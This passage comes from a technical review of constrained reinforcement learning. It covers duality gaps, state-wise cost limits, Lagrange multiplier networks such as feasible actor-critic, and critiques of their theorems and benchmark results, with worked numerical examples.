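The possible occupancy measures also form a convex set, so the average ρ of two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy can be memoryless, choosing its action from the current state alone. Its probability of choosing action a in state s is ρ(s,a) divided by the sum of ρ(s,·) over all actions.

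Suppose one policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 4, and another has a return of 2 and a cost of 0. Then a third policy has the average of their returns, 6, and the average of their costs, 2. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit. This concavity closes the duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) uses the same visit frequencies in a linear program, where strong duality is a standard result.

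A neural network can represent only some policies, but Paternain and colleagues showed that this limit adds little to the duality gap if the network is flexible enough. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in every state, the two policies' occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in each state can change the occupancy measure by up to 0.1.

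### When paths from different starts merge

The theorem for CMDPs allows several constraints, but they all average over the same start distribution. State-wise limits apply to each start state separately, and a single policy has to satisfy them all. If paths from different start states never meet, as in the first example, the problem splits into a separate one for each start state. If they do meet, strong duality can fail.

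Suppose a robot starts in A or B with equal probability, and a crossing is accessible from both. From A, it goes to the crossing with probability p, for a reward of 9 and a cost of 2, and otherwise stays put for nothing. From B, it always reaches the crossing, with no reward or cost on the way. At the crossing, it takes a shortcut with probability q, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, the limits are

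$$p(2+q) \le 1 \ \text{ from A}, \qquad q \le 1 \ \text{ from B}$$

If the robot never takes the shortcut, p can be 1/2, and the average return is (4.5 + 0)/2 = 2.25. If it always takes the shortcut, p can be only 1/3, and the average is about 2.17. Intermediate values of q also give less than 2.25.

However, the lowest bound that any multipliers can give is 2.5, reached at λ(A) = 4 and λ(B) = 0, where two policies tie. One always leaves A and never takes the shortcut (p = 1, q = 0), and the other does the opposite (p = 0, q = 1). Switching between them on alternate runs gives an average return of 2.5 and an average cost from A of 1. But a memoryless policy that averages their action probabilities has p = q = 1/2, so its cost from A is 1/2 × 2.5 = 1.25, which exceeds the limit.

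The averaging step in the proof fails here. To match the average visit frequencies, the robot would have to skip the shortcut whenever it came from A and take it half the time when it came from B. A memoryless policy can't do this because it uses the same q at the crossing wherever the robot came from.

A robot that remembers its start can make this distinction by refusing the shortcut after starting in A and always taking it after starting in B. With p = 1/2, its returns are 4.5 and 1, an average of 2.75, and it meets both limits. With memory, the problem splits into one CMDP per start, each with zero duality gap under the usual conditions.

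Cordiano and colleagues prove strong duality in this form for joint chance constraints. They fix one start state at a time and allow the policy to depend on the whole history. Their proof combines two policies by choosing one at random at the start and following it throughout the run, which requires memory of the choice.

In practice, paths usually merge. A car can reach the same stretch of road from thousands of starting points, and most driving policies have no record of where it started.

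### A limit of zero

Slater's condition also keeps the multipliers finite. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, give the bound

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{\text{best return within the limit} - \text{return of the strictly safe policy}}{\text{slack of the strictly safe policy}}$$

For start A in the first example, the policy that never takes the risky action has a return of 0 and a slack of 1. The bound is therefore (4/3 − 0)/1 = 4/3, which equals the exact multiplier.

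If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, no policy can have an expected cost below the limit. The slack is therefore zero for every safe policy, and the bound becomes uninformative.

Sometimes this does no harm. With a limit of zero in start A, any multiplier above 4/3 makes the safe action the best one. But suppose the agent can choose an action a anywhere between 0 and 1, with a reward of √a and a cost of a. Only a = 0 meets the limit. For a multiplier λ of 1/2 or more, the action that maximises √a − λa is

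$$a = \frac{1}{4\lambda^2}$$

which is positive however large λ becomes. Dual ascent therefore keeps raising the multiplier, even though the state is perfectly feasible. With a step size of 0.1, λ is about 42 after a million updates and the remaining cost is about 0.00014. The policy is nearly safe, but a steadily growing multiplier no longer shows that a state is infeasible.

*Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) studies a similar problem in continuous-time control, where the system must never leave an allowed region. It replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows with the distance outside the region, up to a cap. The value of the penalised problem approaches the constrained value as the penalty weight grows without bound, but at any finite weight the system may still leave the region.

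A small positive limit restores Slater's condition wherever some policy's cost is below that limit. A reachability constraint can also restore it, because the worst safety value of a safe trajectory can be well below zero. However, that value is a maximum over steps rather than a sum, so the proof based on occupancy measures does not cover it.

### One policy that is best in every state

Without constraints, a single deterministic policy can be optimal from every state, but Ding and colleagues point out that the optimal policy of a CMDP often depends on the start distribution. In the first example, a limit on the average rules out the risky action in B when the two starts are equally likely. If every run started in B, the best policy would take that action a quarter of the time.

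Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) still ask for uniform optimality in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where they look for a deterministic policy that maximises reward in all states subject to a probabilistic constraint. Requiring a deterministic policy can itself create a duality gap. In the first example, such a policy takes the risky action either always or never. Only "never" meets the limits, so the best return is 0, while the bound from the multipliers is still 0.79.

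When a limit applies in every state, meeting it in one state can also require giving up reward in another. Suppose the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state must be at most 10 percent. State 2 offers a large reward at a risk of exactly 10 percent. State 1 leads to state 2 but carries an unavoidable 5 percent risk on the way, so the total risk from state 1 is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5 percent. To meet the limit from state 1, a memoryless policy has to give up some of the reward in state 2, even on runs that start there.

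*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2024) studies this kind of limit and describes the problem as hard. It aims for a Pareto-optimal policy, one that no other policy can improve on in one respect without doing worse in another. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) also constrains every reachable state, but its training method adaptively suppresses the task-reward objective.

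### The right multiplier and the wrong policy

Even when the gap is zero, the correct multipliers may not determine the correct policy. In start A, every p is equally good at λ = 4/3. Suppose λ is currently 1.3, the step size is 0.1, and the agent fully optimises its policy in every round.

| Round | λ | Best p | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
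| 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1 | 3 | +0.2 |

The cycle then repeats. The agent takes the risky action in one round out of three, so its average p is 1/3, the correct value. But the policy in any single round has p = 0 or p = 1. Stopping training after round 1 gives a policy whose cost is three times the limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect with a monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It can't stay at the base or move directly from one site to the other. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much time as possible at the base. An optimal policy chooses between the available moves with a coin toss. But the optimal multiplier is 1 for both sites, and at those values every policy maximises the Lagrangian. With other multipliers, the policy that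 maximises it is extreme, such as never leaving one site.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by giving the policy the current multipliers as an extra input. During training, the agent learns the best policy for each of a wide range of multiplier values. The dual updates continue after deployment, so if the agent has spent too little time at a site, that site's multiplier rises until the policy sends the agent there. They proved that the long-run averages then satisfy the constraints with probability one and that the reward is close to optimal, provided that a strictly feasible policy exists and training has found the best policy for each multiplier.

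The agent adapts more slowly if the multipliers keep updating but it doesn't receive them as an input, because it has to relearn its policy whenever they change. In the monitoring task, one multiplier passed its threshold after about 382,000 ten-step rollouts, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. A harder version had four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time. With the multipliers as an input, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

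This works for monitoring because extra time at a site today can make up for too little yesterday. It is much less suitable for safety. Switching between a policy with a cost of 3 and one with a cost of 0 satisfies a limit on the long-run average, but the runs under the first policy are still dangerous.

Ding and colleagues make the final policy converge. One of their two algorithms adds a small reward for randomness and a term that discourages large multipliers. In start A, the reward for randomness removes the tie, so each multiplier has exactly one best p. The two terms also shift the solution. With a weight of 0.1 on each, the process would settle at a multiplier of about 1.35 and a cost of about 1.13, slightly above the limit. A designer can compensate by training with a stricter limit. The convergence proofs are for CMDPs with a fixed start distribution, so they do not cover a multiplier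 network with separate limits for each start.

Cordiano and colleagues claim that dual ascent leads to a deterministic policy that is optimal and within the limit. Their proof relies on the risk of successive policies settling to a single value. From a starting state like A, the risk keeps jumping between two values, and the optimal policy has to randomise.

### Can stricter limits increase the return?

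When every start state is feasible, state-wise limits are at least as strict as a limit on the average (Ma et al., Theorem 8), so the best return under them can't be higher than under the average limit. In the first example, it falls from 1.33 to 0.79.

In Theorem 9, however, they claim that the best return under the state-wise limits is at least as high as the best return under the limit on the average. Both theorems can be true only if these two returns are equal whenever every starting state is feasible.

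The error is in Lemma 10, which the proof of Theorem 9 relies on. If a function f(x, y) is convex in x and y together, minimising it over y gives a convex function g(x), but the lemma states that g is concave. For example, minimising x² + y² over y gives x², which is convex.

For the general proof, we take two values of x and, for each, the y that minimises f. Because f is convex, its value at the midpoint of these two pairs is at most the average of the two minima. Minimising over y at the midpoint of x cannot raise this value. So g at the midpoint is at most the average of g at the two ends, which means g is convex.

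The proof of Theorem 9 requires the value at the average state to be at least the average value over all states. This inequality holds for concave functions but is reversed for convex ones.

A one-step problem confirms that the theorem itself is false, not just its proof. The starting state s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent picks an action a between 0 and 1. The reward is a, the cost is a + s, and the cost limit is 1.5. Both functions are linear, so they satisfy the theorem's assumptions about their shape, and a = 0 is strictly safe from every starting state.

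With a limit on the average, the agent can always choose a = 1 and get a return of 1, because the average cost is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Under state-wise limits, a can be at most 1.5 − s, so the agent must choose a below 1 whenever s is above 0.5, and the best return is 0.875. Ma and colleagues concede that their assumptions "may be a little strong", but this problem satisfies them and is still a counterexample to the result.

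State-wise limits can increase the return when some starts are infeasible, because the state-wise problem exempts those starts, whereas an average limit counts their cost. Suppose we replace start B in the first example with a start C that has no reward and an unavoidable cost of 1.5. To keep the average cost at 1, the agent can take the risky action in A only a sixth of the time, for an average return of 0.33. With C exempt, it can take that action a third of the time, which raises the average return to 0.67 and the average cost to 1.25. The paper's abstract reports higher average rewards than earlier methods. Theorem 9 can't explain this, but exempt starts or better optimisation could.

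### Where multiplier networks came from

Ma and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first model-free method to consider safety for each start state. Two years earlier, in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) had trained a network to output a multiplier for each state. But their goal was for robots to complete a task with as little control effort as possible, because agents trained only for reward often switch their motors rapidly between extremes.

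Their formulation therefore minimises cost and sets a floor on reward. A floor on the average would let a walking robot alternate between fast and slow, so they impose one in every state that the policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big] \ge \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every visited state } s$$

where $Q_r(s,a)$ is the expected return after action a and $\bar r$ is the desired reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and a desired reward of 0.9, the floor is 90. Because $Q_r$ adds up future rewards, the robot can still fall below 0.9 on a single step and make up for it later.

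A large state space has too many constraints to store their multipliers in a table. Bohez and colleagues assume that nearby states have similar multipliers, so a network can learn them from samples and generalise to new states. The same network also estimates future reward and cost.

They warn that the floor may be unreachable in some states, such as when a pendulum is still swinging up, and suggest making the floor depend on the state. To stop a large multiplier from destabilising training, they divide the whole objective by λ + 1. The weights on reward and cost are then λ/(λ + 1) and 1/(λ + 1), which add up to 1.

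The multipliers of Bohez and colleagues, Cordiano and colleagues and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues depend on different things, as the table shows.

| Work | What determines the multiplier | What it enforces | Changes during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohez and colleagues | The current state | A floor on reward from each visited state onwards | Yes, as the state changes |
| Cordiano and colleagues | The start state | A limit on the risk of the whole run | No |
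| Calvo-Fullana and colleagues | Past shortfalls and surpluses | Requirements on long-run averages | Yes, through dual updates |

At the crossing, a multiplier that depends on the start state is 4.5 if the robot started in A and 0 if it started in B, so the robot avoids the shortcut in the first case and takes it in the second. A multiplier that depends on the current state has the same value there wherever the robot started. Ma and colleagues define their multipliers on start states, but their policy receives only the current state, so it can't treat the two cases differently.

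The assumption that nearby states have similar multipliers is also least reliable at the edge of the largest feasible region. For example, the braking car needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the constraint forbids any collision, the multiplier can converge to a finite value when the car is 10.1 m from the wall, but it grows without bound at 9.9 m.

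## How does feasible actor-critic train a multiplier network, and how well did it work?

Nobody knows the right multipliers in advance, so an algorithm has to learn them at the same time as the policy. In 2021, Ma and colleagues proposed feasible actor-critic (FAC) as a way to do this. FAC extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns from a replay buffer and gives the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably. Researchers have since changed much of the design but still use FAC as a baseline.

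### Five networks

FAC trains five networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.

| Network | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward critics | The expected return after action a in state s | As in SAC |
| Cost critic | The expected discounted cost after action a in state s | Reduce the error against a one-step target |
| Policy | A probability distribution over actions | Raise return, minus the priced cost |
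| Multiplier network | The multiplier λ(s) | Dual ascent |

For a stored step with cost c and next state s′, the cost critic's target is

$$c + \gamma_c\, \bar Q_c(s', a')$$

where a′ is an action that the current policy would take in s′, $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs and $\bar Q_c$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. With $\gamma_c$ = 0.99, an unsafe step with a cost of 1 that leads to a state with an estimated cost of 8 has a target of 1 + 7.92 = 8.92. SAC guards against overestimating reward by using the lower of its two reward estimates. FAC has only one cost critic, so it has no similar protection against underestimating danger.

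The policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B},\, a \sim \pi}\big[\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q_r(s,a) + \lambda(s)\,(Q_c(s,a) - d)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the replay buffer and α sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The multiplier network uses only the last term, and moves its weights in the direction that increases

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B},\, a \sim \pi}\big[\lambda(s)\,(Q_c(s,a) - d)\big]$$

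This raises λ(s) where the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lowers it where there is slack.

### The order of updates

The agent acts in the environment and stores each step in a buffer that holds 500,000 steps. Training then repeats the following updates on random batches of 256 stored steps.

1. Update all three critics at every gradient step.
2. Update the policy and α at every second gradient step in the speed-limit tasks, or every fourth in Safety Gym.
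3. Update the multiplier network at every sixth gradient step in the speed-limit tasks, or every twelfth in Safety Gym.

The policy therefore gets three updates for each update of the multiplier network, which gives it some time to adjust to the current penalties before they change.

Ma and colleagues also delay the first multiplier update until the estimated costs are close to the limit. They don't explain this choice in detail, but dual ascent adds up past violations, so an early start could build up large multipliers before the policy has learned anything. The penalty would then stay too high long after the agent became safe. They report that these measures made training much more stable, although they still list oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier updates as weaknesses.

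### One update in a safe state and one in a dangerous state

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the agent can take a quick route or a detour from each of two states. In state A, the quick route has a return of 20 and a cost of 8, and the detour has a return of 18 and a cost of 3. In state B, the quick route has a return of 20 and a cost of 16, and the detour has a return of 16 and a cost of 6. The table shows one multiplier update with a step size of 0.05, ignoring the bonus for randomness.

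| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier before | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Current choice | Detour | Quick route |
| Expected cost | 3 | 16 |
| Change in multiplier | 0.05 × (3 − 10) = −0.35 | 0.05 × (16 − 10) = +0.30 |
| Multiplier after | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| New score of quick route | 20 − 0.15 × 8 = 18.8 | 20 − 0.5 × 16 = 12 |
| New score of detour | 18 − 0.15 × 3 = 17.55 | 16 − 0.5 × 6 = 13 |
| New choice | Quick route | Detour |

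The update corrects the agent's excessive caution in A and its recklessness in B. With a single multiplier for two equally common states, the average excess would be (−7 + 6)/2 = −0.5, so the penalty would fall slightly in both states, even though B is dangerous.

The table treats the two multipliers as separate numbers. In FAC they come from the same network, so an update that raises λ(B) also changes λ(A), especially if the two states are similar. FAC takes far smaller steps than those in the table, with a learning rate that starts at 0.00005.

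### Start states and the replay buffer

The theorems about FAC weight each state by its probability as a start state, but the training losses sample states from the replay buffer. In an episode of 1,000 steps, only one stored step begins in a start state, so about one in four batches of 256 includes such a step. The buffer also contains states that older policies visited, so its mix of states is out of date. The cost estimates for those states need not be out of date, because the cost critic is meant to estimate what the current policy would do from them.

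A different weighting only rescales the multipliers of states with a positive weight, so it is not a problem in itself. Training on all visited states makes the intended constraint stricter.

The multiplier network gets very little training on rare states. Suppose a group of similar states turns up once in 100,000 steps. A full buffer holds about five examples, and about one batch in 390 includes one. Since the multiplier network trains on only every twelfth batch in Safety Gym, it trains on that group about once every 4,700 gradient steps. Between those updates, the group's multiplier changes only as a side effect of updates for other states.

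Once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the training data near it can also disappear. New steps gradually replace the stored ones from that area, leaving no data to keep the multiplier there at its old value. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that such shifts can erase valid penalties for states that are still dangerous.

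FAC's policy loss also differs from the theoretical Lagrangian, in which a start state's multiplier weights cost throughout the run that follows. FAC's loss applies to each action only the multiplier of the state in which the agent takes it. Suppose a start state has an unavoidable cost of 3 and then leads to a fork, where a fast route costs 9 and a slow route costs 5. Ignoring discounting, the start state is feasible with a limit of 10, because the slow route brings the total to 8.

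At the fork, however, the fast route's cost of 9 is within the limit, so the multiplier there falls to zero and the agent keeps taking the fast route for its higher reward. The total cost from the start is then 12, which is over the limit, so the start state's multiplier rises at every update. This has no effect because the agent has no choice to make there. FAC finds the safe policy only if the network happens to spread some of that penalty to the fork.

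The theorems therefore don't guarantee that a trained FAC policy is safe from any particular state, so the case for the algorithm depends on its experiments.

### Robots with a speed limit

Ma and colleagues first trained three simulated robots to walk or run with a speed limit of 1.5. They compared FAC with three methods that limit the average cost over start states: Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and the Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

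| Method | HalfCheetah return | Speed | Walker2d return | Speed | Ant return | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 1,318 | 1.46 | 1,651 | 1.30 | 2,121 | 1.48 |
| CPO | 1,303 | 1.41 | 979 | 1.32 | 1,898 | 1.44 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 967 | 1.43 | 1,483 | 1.67 | 2,017 | 1.52 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,180 | 1.63 | 460 | 1.50 | 1,646 | 1.43 |

FAC had the highest average return on every task and kept the average speed below the limit. Its lead over CPO on HalfCheetah is negligible because CPO's return had a standard deviation of 120 across seeds. On Walker2d, FAC and TRPO-Lagrangian both had standard deviations above 300, about twice the gap between their average returns.

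These figures are weak evidence of safety in each state. A robot that spends half its time at a speed of 2.0 and half at 0.9 would pass this test, because its average speed is 1.45.

### Robots among obstacles

The two Safety Gym tasks are closer to what the method was designed for. In Point-Button, a simple robot has to press buttons while avoiding static and moving obstacles. In Car-Goal, a car-like robot has to reach a series of goals. At most 10 percent of steps may be unsafe, which Ma and colleagues convert to a limit of 10 on the expected discounted cost from each state.

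In these tests, an episode counts as dangerous if more than 10 percent of its steps are unsafe, so a robot can take 100 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode without the episode being counted. The table gives the average return and rate of unsafe steps over five seeds at the end of training, and the number of dangerous episodes in 100 tests of the final policies.

| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe steps | Dangerous episodes |
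|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | FAC | 17.08 | 6.4% | 3 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.76 | 10.5% | 52 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.48 | 11.1% | 66 |
| | CPO | 25.67 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Car-Goal | FAC | 7.51 | 6.1% | 8 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.49 | 12.3% | 69 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.99 | 9.8% | 47 |
| | CPO | 18.62 | 16.7% | 77 |

FAC had far fewer dangerous episodes, a difference too large to be due to chance, but it also had the lowest return on both tasks. Its return was 9 percent lower than that of TRPO-Lagrangian on Point-Button. On Car-Goal, it was 32 percent lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian, the only other method whose average met the limit. The higher rewards reported in the paper's abstract therefore come only from the speed-limit tasks.

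Ma and colleagues also plotted histograms of the estimated cost from each state in a batch, at several points during training on Point-Button. With FAC, most states were below the limit of 10. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the histogram was roughly symmetrical and peaked near the limit, so about half the states were above it. CPO had even more states above the limit. These histograms are the paper's most direct evidence that the average cost can be acceptable while many states are unsafe.

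The histograms show the critics' estimates, though, rather than measured costs. They also include some states above the limit under FAC, which Ma and colleagues attribute to infeasible states in the batch. That is a strong claim, because the limit is 10 and each unsafe step adds at most 1, so a state is infeasible only if the agent can't avoid at least 11 unsafe steps. Some may instead be feasible states where FAC had not learned to be safe.

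### What else could explain the gain?

The baselines are on-policy methods, which learn only from steps the current policy has just taken, while FAC is off-policy and reuses old steps. The implementations also came from different codebases. So the comparison doesn't show which effects come from the multiplier network and which come from SAC.

It is unclear which side this difference favours. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems from operations research, found that on-policy methods with small updates balanced reward and safety most consistently, and that Lagrangian methods with replay buffers were less consistent. If that also held in Safety Gym, using SAC would have put FAC at a disadvantage on safety.

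A more serious problem is that FAC's average rate of unsafe steps was only about 6 percent. An ordinary Lagrangian method targets an average of exactly 10 percent, so it can meet that target and still exceed 10 percent in about half its episodes. Lowering its limit would make those episodes less common without a multiplier network.

A rough calculation suggests that a stricter limit on the average could account for most of the drop from 66 dangerous episodes to 3, if the spread stayed the same. If the rate of unsafe steps in PPO-Lagrangian's Point-Button episodes follows a bell curve with an average of 11.1 percent, and 66 episodes in 100 exceed 10 percent, the standard deviation is about 2.6 percentage points. Moving the same curve down to FAC's average of 6.4 percent would leave about 8 episodes in 100 above 10 percent.

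A low average is partly to be expected from a per-state limit, because if no state may exceed 10 and many are much safer, the average must be below 10. The paper doesn't compare FAC with a SAC agent that has a single multiplier and a limit strict enough to bring its average down to about 6 percent, which would be needed to show that the network itself helps. If FAC had fewer dangerous episodes than that agent for the same return, the improvement could be attributed to the state-dependent penalties.

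### FAC and a single multiplier in the same codebase

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed some of these differences in their toolkit, *SafeRL-Kit*, by running FAC and an ordinary Lagrangian method on TD3, another off-policy actor-critic algorithm, with the same network sizes, cost limit and multiplier learning rate. They pass the multiplier network's output through the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), to keep FAC's multipliers from becoming negative.

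The experiments used two driving tasks. In SpeedLimit, a race car has to go as far as possible without exceeding 1.5 m/s. In MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator, a car has to reach its destination without hitting anything or leaving the road, in traffic twice as dense as in the original benchmark. The table gives averages over five seeds with 95 percent confidence intervals. Cost is the number of unsafe steps per episode.

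| Method | SpeedLimit reward | SpeedLimit cost | MetaDrive success rate | MetaDrive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiplier | 566 ± 69 | 7.3 ± 3.1 | 74% ± 5 | 9.2 ± 4.9 |
| FAC | 632 ± 35 | 7.8 ± 5.2 | 68% ± 4 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 685 ± 3 | 5.4 ± 0.5 | 73% ± 5 | 4.3 ± 0.7 |

FAC's advantage is much smaller here. On SpeedLimit, the two Lagrangian methods had similar costs and overlapping reward intervals. On MetaDrive, FAC reduced the cost by nearly two thirds but reached the destination slightly less often, so some of that reduction may again come from greater caution.

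Both methods far exceeded their formal limit on SpeedLimit. The limit was an expected discounted cost of 0.1, which corresponds to one unsafe step in 1,000. Both had more than 7 unsafe steps in episodes of at most 500 steps, which is at least 14 times that rate.

The last row is a method that Zhang and colleagues proposed themselves. Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO) has no multiplier network and instead adds the same kind of penalty in every state:

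$$\kappa \cdot \max\{0,\; Q_c(s,a) - d\}$$

with κ fixed at 5. As in RePO, safe states can't offset unsafe ones. In theory, if κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. If two states needed multipliers of 4/3 and 1/4, for instance, a κ of 5 would be enough for both.

EPO did better than FAC on SpeedLimit, and on MetaDrive it had a slightly higher cost and a higher success rate. On these two tasks, a per-state condition with one fixed penalty worked about as well as a learned multiplier for each state. Zhang and colleagues have a stake in this result, but their explanation is plausible: a fixed penalty gives the policy a stable objective, while FAC's objective changes with its multipliers.

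They also found that performance could drop sharply when the multiplier learning rate was too high, particularly with FAC. They recommend a rate far below the policy's, and used 0.00001 for the multipliers and 0.0003 for the policy. Ma and colleagues had started with a higher rate for the multiplier network than for the policy, and slowed the multiplier network by updating it less often.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, made a larger comparison on 45 robot tasks, with two seeds for each. They ran FAC and a single multiplier on TRPO with a cost limit of zero. FAC ended with a lower cost than the single multiplier in only 13 tasks, but a higher return in 36. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the multiplier network improves reward but makes the policy somewhat less safe, the opposite of what happened in the Safety Gym tasks of 2021.

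However, GUARD's version of FAC may not enforce a per-state limit at all. Its published objective multiplies each state's λ(s) by the excess of the average cost $J_c(\pi)$, where Ma and colleagues use the excess from that state. The average cost is the same for every state, so

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big] = \mathbb{E}_s[\lambda(s)]\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

and the whole network acts as one multiplier, equal to its average output. If the code follows this formula, the experiment compares two ways of adjusting a single penalty. The learning rates were 0.0001 for the network and 0.005 for the ordinary multiplier, so a penalty that grew more slowly could explain both the higher returns and the higher costs.

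### Can the multipliers identify infeasible states?

No multiplier becomes infinite in a finite training run, so Ma and colleagues needed a threshold above which a state counts as infeasible. They estimated the typical size of a finite multiplier by dividing the average gradient of the return by the average gradient of the cost, and set the threshold at 2 for the Safety Gym tasks. They treated a state with a multiplier between 0 and 2 as being on the boundary of the feasible region.

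One episode from each task, shown in three frames, illustrates this. In Point-Button, the multiplier is above 2 at first, while moving blocks surround the robot and it turns and waits. The multiplier falls below 2 as the blocks move away and the robot steers around static obstacles, then reaches 0 when the way to the target is clear. In Car-Goal, the multiplier is positive while the car goes around obstacles and 0 once the car can drive straight ahead.

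The multipliers are sensible in these six frames, but the frames don't show how often the classification is wrong. Even the first frame may be misclassified. If the robot can usually wait for the blocks to leave without taking many unsafe steps, then some policy meets the limit and the state is feasible.

In Ma and colleagues' braking-car task, the true safe region is known. They trained a policy with a limit on the average and ran it from about 10,000 combinations of distance and speed, to show how poorly its safe region matched the true one. They did not report the same test for FAC's multipliers.

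Such a test might reveal the indicator's weaknesses. A threshold based on typical multipliers can misclassify a feasible state as infeasible if staying safe there means giving up an unusually large amount of reward. It can also miss slightly infeasible states, whose multipliers rise slowly. In the fork example, the start state is feasible, but its multiplier still grows without bound.

Errors in the cost critic have the same effect. If the true cost from a state is 9.5 but the critic keeps estimating 10.5, the multiplier rises at every update. Ma and colleagues argue that the multiplier is more informative than the cost estimate, because a high cost alone doesn't show whether a better policy could reduce it. That is an advantage in principle, but the multiplier is trained on those same estimates, so it can't be more reliable than they are in states where an error persists.

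Using large multipliers as a warning also conflicts with stable training. In their later study of model-free methods, Zhang and colleagues point out that multipliers that tend to infinity in critically dangerous states can cause numerical problems. Capping the multipliers to prevent this also limits how clearly they can separate infeasible states from feasible ones where satisfying the constraint sacrifices a lot of reward. When Zhang and colleagues mapped FAC's multipliers in their 2026 re-test, high-speed states looked almost uniformly dangerous, whether or not an obstacle was nearby.

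## What have later multiplier-network methods changed?

FAC limits the expected discounted cost from each state and trains its multipliers by gradient ascent. Some later methods constrain a different quantity, and others update the multipliers differently because FAC's training was unstable.

### Constraining the worst step

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) keeps the multiplier network but constrains the reachability value $F^\pi(s)$, the worst safety value on the trajectory from $s$. The policy should maximise its return from each feasible start, subject to $F^\pi(s) \le 0$. No policy can meet that condition from an infeasible start, so the aim there is to minimise the worst violation.

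The algorithm doesn't know in advance which starts are feasible, so it applies the same expression to all of them:

$$\min_\pi \max_{0 \le \lambda \le \lambda_{\max}} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[-V_r^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\,F^\pi(s)\big]$$

At an infeasible starting state, F stays positive and the multiplier rises to its cap. If the cap is 100, reducing the worst violation by 0.1 counts as much as 10 units of return, so safety dominates the objective. Yu and colleagues prove that as the cap goes to infinity, the solution of the capped problem approaches that of the original problem, provided each problem has a unique solution.

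Training uses states from a replay buffer or recent trajectories. The safety critic $Q_h$ learns from the discounted reachability recursion for the current policy. Policy updates lower the average of $-Q_r(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,Q_h(s,\pi(s))$ over these states, and multiplier-network updates raise it.

The reachability value F is negative wherever the agent has room to spare, so a multiplier can fall again once the policy is safe. For the braking car with 5 m to spare, F is −5, and one update with a step size of 0.01 lowers the multiplier by 0.05. A count of unsafe steps with a limit of zero can never lower the multiplier, because the count can't be negative.

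However, the reachability value ignores how long a violation lasts. So when a robot is at the deepest point it will reach in a hazard, the penalty gives it no incentive to leave, no matter how large the multiplier is.

Yu and colleagues prove that training converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. They assume finite sets of states and actions, smooth networks, and a policy that is safe from every feasible start. The critics must learn faster than the policy, and the policy faster than the multipliers, with the ratio of each slower step size to the faster one shrinking to zero. For example, step sizes at update $k$ of $k^{-0.6}$ for the critics, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $1/k$ for the multipliers would work.

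These assumptions are hard to satisfy together because the proof differentiates with respect to the action, which isn't possible with a finite set of actions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments have continuous states and actions, and that the smoothness of neural networks is an open question. The ratios between their learning rates also rise during training, whereas the assumptions require them to fall. In the drone task, the multiplier's rate rises from 3 to 10 percent of the policy's, and the policy's rate rises from 20 to 100 percent of the critics'.

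In the simplest experiment, a point moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5, and its position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. Its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2 × 0.5) = v², so a point moving right at speed 2 must be at position 1 or further left. The learned region closely matched the one that a standard numerical solver computed.

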